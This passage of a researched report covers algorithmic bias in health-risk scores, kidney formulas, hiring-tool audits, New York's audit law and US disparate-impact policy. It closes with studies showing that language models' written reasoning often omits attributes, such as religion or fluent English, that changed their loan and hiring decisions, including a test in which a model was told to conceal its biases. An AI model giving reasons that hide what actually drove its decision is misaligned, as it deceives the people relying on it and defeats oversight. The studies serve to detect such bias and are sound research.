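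Optum does not appear to have published evidence that it used the new target in the product, and no later independent audit of Impact Pro seems to be public. The researchers offered free help to health systems that used such tools. One of the researchers wrote in December 2019 that there were "many takers", but it is not clear which health systems changed their scores or what happened to their patients. In February 2024 Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", but he did not say which ones.

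The day after the study appeared, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called the results "unlawful in New York", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. The outcome of their inquiry does not seem to be public. In July 2024 the financial services department told insurers to test their AI systems for bias, but that guidance, described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, covers underwriting and pricing, not the choice of patients for extra care.

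Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to large insurers after the study, and Obermeyer believes their letters had a great effect. Wyden was less satisfied. In his opening remarks at the 2024 hearing, *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (Wyden, 2024), he said the flawed tool had come into general use because "there was nobody watching", and complained that the federal health department still did not oversee such systems.

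### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist and co-author of the study, drew an optimistic lesson from it in the New York Times. His article *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the study with an experiment that he and Marianne Bertrand had published 15 years earlier. They answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks.

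That experiment took months of faxing résumés and waiting for voicemail. It showed that employers were biased on average but could not prove that any one firm was at fault. There was also no obvious remedy, since training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. The health score was far easier to investigate because the researchers could compare its output for many patients. It was also easier to change. Mullainathan remarks that software can be updated, while the "wetware" in our brains is much less pliable, and he reports that both his team and the manufacturer built prototypes that would fix the bias.

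His condition was that companies store the data they used to build and test their algorithms, and that a well-funded agency with trained auditors examine it. The United States had no such system. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan make the argument at greater length and likewise say that algorithms can be a force for equity "with the right safeguards in place".

The health case only partly supports him on detection. The analysis was simple once the team had the data, but researchers can rarely get both a proprietary algorithm and the patient records needed to test it. A hospital could easily have refused this study, an option the employers in the résumé experiment didn't have.

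The technical repair was quick. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but choosing the variable is hard. A count of chronic conditions, for example, gives a mild case the same weight as a severe one. It also depends on diagnosis, so it may miss illness in people who see doctors least, and the new target could then keep a weaker form of the old bias.

Mullainathan's argument is weakest on adoption. Whether this model changed depended on managers at Optum, insurers and hospitals, who had their own reasons to care about cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight leading insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment. The case shows that a biased algorithm can be easy to fix in a laboratory, but not that its owners will fix it. The regulator in Mullainathan's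 argument would have made them do so, but it did not exist.

Some evidence still supports his low opinion of the alternative. The hospital's doctors did little to offset the score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that in unpublished comparisons in health, criminal justice and education, his team had found algorithms to be biased, but less so than people.

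### The kidney formula and the return of lost time

American medicine later corrected another biased formula and compensated some of the people it had harmed. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which they calculate from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. For decades the usual formulas also included race. Studies from the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed this to greater muscle mass, so the formulas raised Black patients' estimates by about 16–18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

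A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys and can delay a transplant. Patients not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a donor kidney when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the formula without race gives both an eGFR of 18. The white patient's waiting time begins. The race adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate by 16%, to 20.9, so her waiting time does not begin until her estimate without the adjustment falls to about 17.

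Optum's model was biased because it predicted cost instead of need, even though it excluded race. The kidney formula was biased because it included race. Anyone could read that formula and calculate how the race term affected any patient's result, yet it stayed in use for decades, so publishing a formula is not enough to get it corrected. The change came after the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race in 2021.

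The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, banned formulas with a race term from 27 July 2022. The ban helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that existing ones had lost. In January 2023 the network therefore gave every kidney transplant programme a year to notify its candidates, check its whole list and request corrected waiting times for all who were eligible (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). To qualify, a Black candidate needed a past estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term, according to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023). One woman told Good Morning America that her starting date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

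By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change among other candidates was not statistically significant. Rates then fell gradually at the same pace in both groups, so the redress probably had little to do with the later decline. The study was not a randomised trial, but the contrast between the two groups is good evidence that restoring waiting time led to more transplants.

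Not every eligible patient benefited from the policy. In April 2024, researchers at one transplant centre examined the records of 274 eligible Black patients for *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* and found that only 109 had received waiting time back. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove their case, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. The policy also does not help people who never joined the list because the old formula kept them from seeing a specialist in time. Investigators quoted in Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* found that some centres applied the policy more consistently than others.

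The network's minority affairs committee still tracks waiting times, transplants and deaths among Black candidates, as OPTN (2024) describes. Since September 2025, stricter rules have required programmes to tell each candidate whether they found evidence of lost time. Programmes must also have a written procedure for confirming a candidate's race. The formula no longer uses race, but a record of it is needed to identify the candidates the old formula harmed.

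No comparable effort seems to exist for patients whom the health-risk score passed over. One would be harder to organise because the scores and records are scattered among Optum's customers, and a missed place on a care programme cannot be restored the way waiting time on a list can. But a hospital that kept its old scores could look for patients like Denise and offer them a place now.

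## Hiring tools that passed their bias audits

To correct biased algorithms, Mullainathan proposed a well-funded agency whose auditors could examine companies' stored data. Hiring software has come closer to this kind of scrutiny than health scores have. Some vendors test their own products and publish the results, and since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish an independent audit of certain tools. But an audit that averages over many jobs can miss a disparity that affects a large share of applicants. This happened with pymetrics, a vendor whose online games screened applicants for 156 mostly large employers.

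### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, which the invented lender passed, American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring practice has adverse impact if it screens out one group disproportionately, whether or not the employer intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, may investigate if the ratio is low. But the rule is not the legal test of discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

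The rule does not account for whether rejected applicants would have been good at the job, which employers, like the lender, rarely find out.

When few people apply, a low ratio can be due to chance. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, their study of pymetrics, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) therefore count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. The test statistic is:

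**z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

The gap is statistically significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. If the two groups had equal chances, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twenty.

Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants pass. The ratio is 0.6 and z is −2.9, so there is adverse impact. If 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 pass, the ratio is still 0.6, but z is only −0.9 and the gap could easily be due to chance. If 10,000 people apply from each group, and 45% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants pass, z is −7.1 and the gap is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.9, so the rule does not flag it.

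### Games instead of CVs

Many hiring tools work from CVs, which language models can now read and rank, and a CV contains names, schools and hobbies that can reveal race or sex. pymetrics instead had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. It built its models for particular jobs in this way:

1. The employer chose at least 50 people who already did the job, and pymetrics took their results on the games.
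2. pymetrics trained a model to tell those employees apart from randomly chosen people in its database.
3. Each applicant played the games, and the model turned the results into a score between 0 and 1.
4. pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, which was about 58% of them. With an average of 2,404 applications per position, the employer was unlikely to look at the rest.

This method uses current staff as the standard for a good employee. The game results can act as a proxy for race if members of some racial group tend to play differently for reasons unrelated to the work.

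pymetrics knew of this danger and tried to correct each model during training. In 2021, outside researchers inspected seven of its models in a study that the company funded, and found that the training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. Researchers at pymetrics later published selection rates for many demographic groups and reported no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American law.

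### Passing overall and failing by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, they got the same reassuring result as the company. Black applicants had the lowest selection rate of the four largest racial groups, at 52.5%, and white applicants the highest, at 58.3%, which gives a ratio of 0.90. But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers also tested each position separately.

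| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are fairly conservative. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of the positions tested would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants.

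Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. The results were worse for Black women when race and sex were analyzed together, with 44% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact on Black women.

Pooling can hide a disparity because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures, job A could be the warehouse and job B the finance firm:

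| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.4 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, but both jobs break the rule. Job B has adverse impact on Black applicants, and Job A has adverse impact on white applicants, who pass at 0.71 times the Black rate. The warehouse's higher pass rate for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant whom the finance firm rejects.

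At pymetrics, dilution across positions seems to have mattered more than cancellation between them, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions where they fared badly. If those applications had passed at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 would have passed, a shortfall of about 29 percentage points. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, three-quarters of which went to other positions, the shortfall is only about 7 points, too small to break the four-fifths rule.

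About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The researchers could test only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so they expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who did not.

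The 2021 study examined how seven models were trained, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at what happened to real applicants for hundreds of jobs, so the two sets of findings do not contradict each other. The findings of Bommasani and colleagues do show that correcting a model during training does not guarantee equal results in use. The cause of the failure is unknown. One possibility is that the people whose data pymetrics used to check a model differed from those who later applied for the job. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start addressing any negative findings before publication and to have the paper describe that work, but the main text mentions none. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, so the results may not describe the product sold today.

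The study also cannot show that any employer broke the law. The researchers did not know how well the people hired did their jobs, so they could not tell whether the games identified good workers or whether a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. They did not know how recruiters used the recommendations, either.

### Rejected everywhere

A shared vendor can also cause the same person to fail repeatedly. pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them whenever that person applied for another job with any of its clients. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so a person who failed at one was bound to fail at the other.

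Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If each application had independently failed at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance, whatever the number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, though that is only about 21 people.

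The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and the least successful applicant passed 52. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs plausibly related to those they had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Some people may be rejected everywhere because they are less suited to the jobs, and the study could not measure suitability. Its comparison with ordinary hiring does not rule out this explanation. The comparison relied on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the firms' rejections looked independent of one another. But the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so few differences in suitability could have led to one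 person being rejected repeatedly.

This pattern is separate from racial bias, because the people rejected everywhere need not belong to any one group. For the same reason, discrimination law mostly does not protect them, since it covers only unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or age.

### New York City's audit law

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that screen people for jobs or promotion. According to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), with its later rules and guidance, an employer may use such a tool only under these conditions:

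- An independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to build, use or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in its vendor or in the employer.
- The employer has published a summary with the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.
- The employer has told candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

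The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares how often members of each group score above the median, but an employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, which the published audit would not show.

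The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that no audit is needed. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched for audit reports and found only 13. They could not conclude that employers without a report had broken the law, because outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

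New York City's Local Law 144 sets no passing score for bias audits. In one of the city's own examples, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish those results and keep using the tool without violating the law. The city's guidance says that the law requires no particular action after an audit, and refers employers to federal, state and city discrimination laws.

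This division of labour exists partly because discrimination law has no fixed pass mark either. Employers can defend a disparity by showing that the test serves a legitimate business purpose, and an audit of selection rates doesn't measure that. A pass mark would also be unreliable for small groups. The example above has only 12 Asian women, so a few different scores would change the ratio a great deal. Still, the arrangement relies on someone else to act on a bad result, and the audit may not give them the information they need.

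The pymetrics disparity could have gone unnoticed under the rules because an auditor may combine data from several employers. The city's guidance says the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. In another of the city's examples, a vendor collects applicant data from multiple employers and the auditor calculates one set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position.

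### What the published audits leave out

The city does not appear to keep a public register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them on company websites and elsewhere. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Employers sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

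Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The tools in these audits were not necessarily biased, because an audit can report more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, and one low ratio may well be due to chance. In the smaller set that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8.

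Missing data is a more serious problem because it makes the good results less reliable as well as the bad ones. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason but does not allow them to estimate anyone's race or sex.

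Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with missing demographic data could change each ratio. Suppose an audit covers 100 Black applicants, of whom 45 pass, and the group with the highest selection rate passes at 50%. The published ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and failed, the Black selection rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all of them were Black and passed, the rate would be 95 of 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27. Black applicants could therefore be at anything from a severe disadvantage to a clear advantage.

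Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group, and when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if a fifth of the known applicants are Black, 10 of the 50 missing people would be too. Even if all 10 failed, the ratio would fall only to 0.82. Some audits with missing data are therefore still useful, but an auditor who leaves out most applicants has little basis for declaring a tool fair.

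Some audits had little connection with actual hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of software from HireVue, a large hiring vendor, on their websites. These audits seemed to contain some of the same results, and readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company's own applicants.

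Companies and auditors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of it failing one.

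### A regulator that found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that a tool was used, know that it needed an audit and know where to report the employer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

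The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the Comptroller's findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. When the department judged possible violations, it did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

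Most of the possible violations went unnoticed, even though the city had a law, published audits and officials whose job was to read them. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department enforcing Local Law 144 has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who developed an aggressive approach at the Federal Trade Commission. But no penalty under the law seems to have been made public.

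### The case against Workday

Applicants can also sue vendors. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In May 2025 the federal court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

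The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs want nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed these classes and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it only sells software and made none of the hiring decisions. It says two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

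Opacity makes this dispute harder for the applicants. To belong to the group, they must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. The pymetrics study gives each side some support. It shows that a vendor's tools can put a group at a disadvantage across many employers, but also that the disadvantage can vary greatly from job to job, which is close to Workday's reason for opposing a group claim. If the judge breaks up the group, each person will have to sue alone and will be much less likely to obtain the data that would reveal a pattern.

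### Which disparities the law should forbid

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk by default, which creates duties for both its providers and the employers who use it. Bommasani and colleagues say those duties start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Local Law 144 is narrower, since it regulates only hiring and promotion and requires little beyond an audit, publication and notice.

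American federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The four-fifths rule is part of disparate impact law, which can hold an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even if the employer didn't intend it to. A plaintiff must first show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

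On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the office's argument that the guidelines punish unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

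Other agencies have acted on similar views. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

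The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers list their staff by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Critics replied that the agency would lose a way to find discrimination. The change could affect New York's Local Law 144, which takes its race and sex categories from those reports.

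Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues for disparate-impact liability in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She writes that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She thinks any screening device should be judged legally by whether it measures what the job requires.

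The pymetrics case gives each side some support. The company had to pay attention to race to correct its models for adverse impact, and opponents of disparate-impact liability object to this kind of pressure. But the disparities that remained were apparently unintended. A law that applied only where discrimination was likely intentional would probably not cover them, however large they were and however poorly the games predicted good work. Plaintiffs would also struggle to meet the stricter demands when a tool is opaque, since proving that an equally effective alternative exists may require access to the vendor's models and data.

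The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch but does not bind the courts, so private lawsuits can continue. States can also make their own rules. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

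## Language models that judge people without stating their reasons

The audit of pymetrics needed four years of records, and about 60% of the applicants in them had no race on file. Researchers can test a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, without any real applicants. In a matched-pair test, they give the model two copies of a CV that differ only in the name, each in a separate conversation, and ask whether to interview the candidate. An employer would notice the same CV under two names, but the model has no memory of one copy when it receives the other. Researchers can therefore repeat the comparison thousands of times and attribute any consistent difference in the decisions to the name.

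Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Matched-pair tests show that this reasoning often leaves out something that changed the decision. A model can therefore remain opaque even when it gives a judge a page of argument instead of the number that COMPAS gave.

### Reasons that fit either decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, act as a loan officer. They gave it two applications with the same finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing too much debt for the applicant's income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response gave religion as a reason.

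One such pair proves little, because a trivial edit can change the decision on a borderline application. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the others. When the decision differed between versions, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

A model's failure to mention a factor need not be deliberate. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, point out that a hidden factor could influence both the reasoning and the answer. They gave models questions with two possible answers and added cues that favoured one. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, were more likely than other models to mention a blatant cue, such as a hint that named an answer, but they seldom mentioned subtle ones,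 such as the order of the options. A name on a CV is a subtle cue, so better reasoning models may still not mention it.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how closely bias in a model's reasoning correlates with bias in its answers. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. They illustrate the format with an imagined example in which two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to say who did it. Without more information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the person of one race is biased.

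In the five models tested, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 would mean one accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, since another language model judged which reasoning was biased. The reasoning did have some influence, because all five models gave less biased answers when the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt. But asking the models to reason step by step made some less biased and others more biased.

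### Counting flipped decisions

Auditors usually have to guess which attributes might matter. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the guessing. They tested seven models on 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. For each kind of decision, the method works like this:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones, and a language model reads three from each. It suggests attributes that might sway a biased judge, such as gender or tone. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
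2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A quality check discards attributes whose edits change too much else. In hiring, 90 of the 260 suggested attributes remained after this check and the removal of a few duplicates.
3. The tested model decides on the unedited applications. If its reasoning cites an attribute as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of cases, the researchers drop that attribute, because they are looking for influences the model does not state.
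4. The tested model decides on both edited versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which the decision flips.
5. They also drop an attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.
6. They test whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. The more attributes they test, the stricter the standard.

The researchers start with 200 applications and add more in stages. They stop early when the evidence is strong or when an attribute is unlikely to reach significance, which cuts the number of queries by about a third.

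Suppose a bank uses this method to find out whether a model favours a formal tone. It writes a formal and an informal version of 2,000 loan applications and gets these decisions:

| | Informal version approved | Informal version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 1,100 | 110 |
| Formal version rejected | 50 | 740 |

The model approves 1,210 of the formal versions (60.5%) and 1,150 of the informal ones (57.5%), a gap of 3 points. The two decisions match in 1,840 pairs, so only the 160 pairs where they differ can provide evidence that tone matters. If tone made no difference, the model would approve only the formal version in about 80 of those pairs and only the informal version in the rest.

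McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. If b pairs flip in one direction and c in the other, a common version of the test statistic is:

**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)**

For the bank, this is 59²/160, or about 21.8. If tone made no difference, a result at least that large would occur about three times in a million.

By the 5% standard that the pymetrics study used, a single result is significant if the statistic is above 3.84. But a bank that tested 50 irrelevant attributes this way would expect two or three to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 attributes is tested at 0.1% and needs a statistic above about 10.8. Tone's statistic is well above that. If the flips had been 95 and 65, the statistic would have been 5.3, which is significant for a single test but not for one of 50.

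The bank then checks the model's reasoning in the 160 flipped pairs. If the reasoning cites tone in 24 of them (15%), the bias counts as unstated. If it cites tone in 60 (37.5%), the method drops tone from its findings, although the model still favours formal writers.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to apply biases and conceal them, and the method found 34 of 40. When they told the model to state its biases openly, the method correctly excluded all 40. The method uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning cites an attribute, and those judgments matched human readers' in 84% of a sample of 100 cases. In most of the errors, the model flagged citations that people did not, so the method is more likely to miss an unstated bias than to wrongly report one.

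### What the seven models favoured

The table shows how many of the seven models had each unstated bias, and the size of the effect in percentage points.

| Decision | Favoured women | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other unstated biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | Spanish ability: 1 model, 4.0 |
| Loan | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | Good English: 3 models, 2.1–4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3–4.4; minority religion: 1 model, 3.7 |
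| University place | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 | None |

No model had an unstated bias towards men or towards the racial majority. In hiring, the racial bias was towards Black-sounding names.

These effects are small. If a model approves 50% of men and 53% of women, the impact ratio is 0.94, which would not cause concern in one of New York's bias audits. But for every 100,000 men who apply, 3,000 fewer are approved than if the same applications had come from women. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. For a third of the detected biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. When the researchers had the edits rewritten for one model, the measured effect of gender on hiring ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points. Karvonen and Marks, who had earlier tested for race and gender bias by hand on the same CVs, found larger gaps of 6 to 12 points.

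The method's main advantage is that it finds biases nobody thought to look for. In one loan application, Li Wei, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584, asked for $3,064 for legal expenses. Google's Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with grammatical errors, citing her low credit score, and approved the version in flawless English, citing her low debts and stable profession. The model approved well-written versions 3.5 points more often, but its reasoning mentioned language in 1% of the relevant cases. Fluent English is a plausible proxy for national origin, so a lender that tested only the effect of names could miss a disadvantage to immigrants.

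Models can act on an attribute without stating it in one task and cite it openly in another. In hiring, good English raised a model's interview rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in its reasoning 79% of the time. Good English may also be a legitimate consideration in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a neutral sense, as Danks and London do, and leave users to judge whether an influence is improper.

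Alibaba's QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. To see whether models favoured language skills in general, the researchers tested French, German, Mandarin and Spanish on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of them, while French and German had little effect. This suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity, but each test used only 200 CVs and none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

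A model can be biased even if the method finds no unstated biases. The method found none in the admissions decisions of Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, largely because the model's reasoning discussed applicants' characteristics so often that the method excluded 87% of the attributes at the start. The reasoning sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage that "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it called such details irrelevant, which the method also counts as citing them. Grok may therefore discuss these characteristics more openly than the other models without being less biased.

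### Why an earlier test pointed the other way

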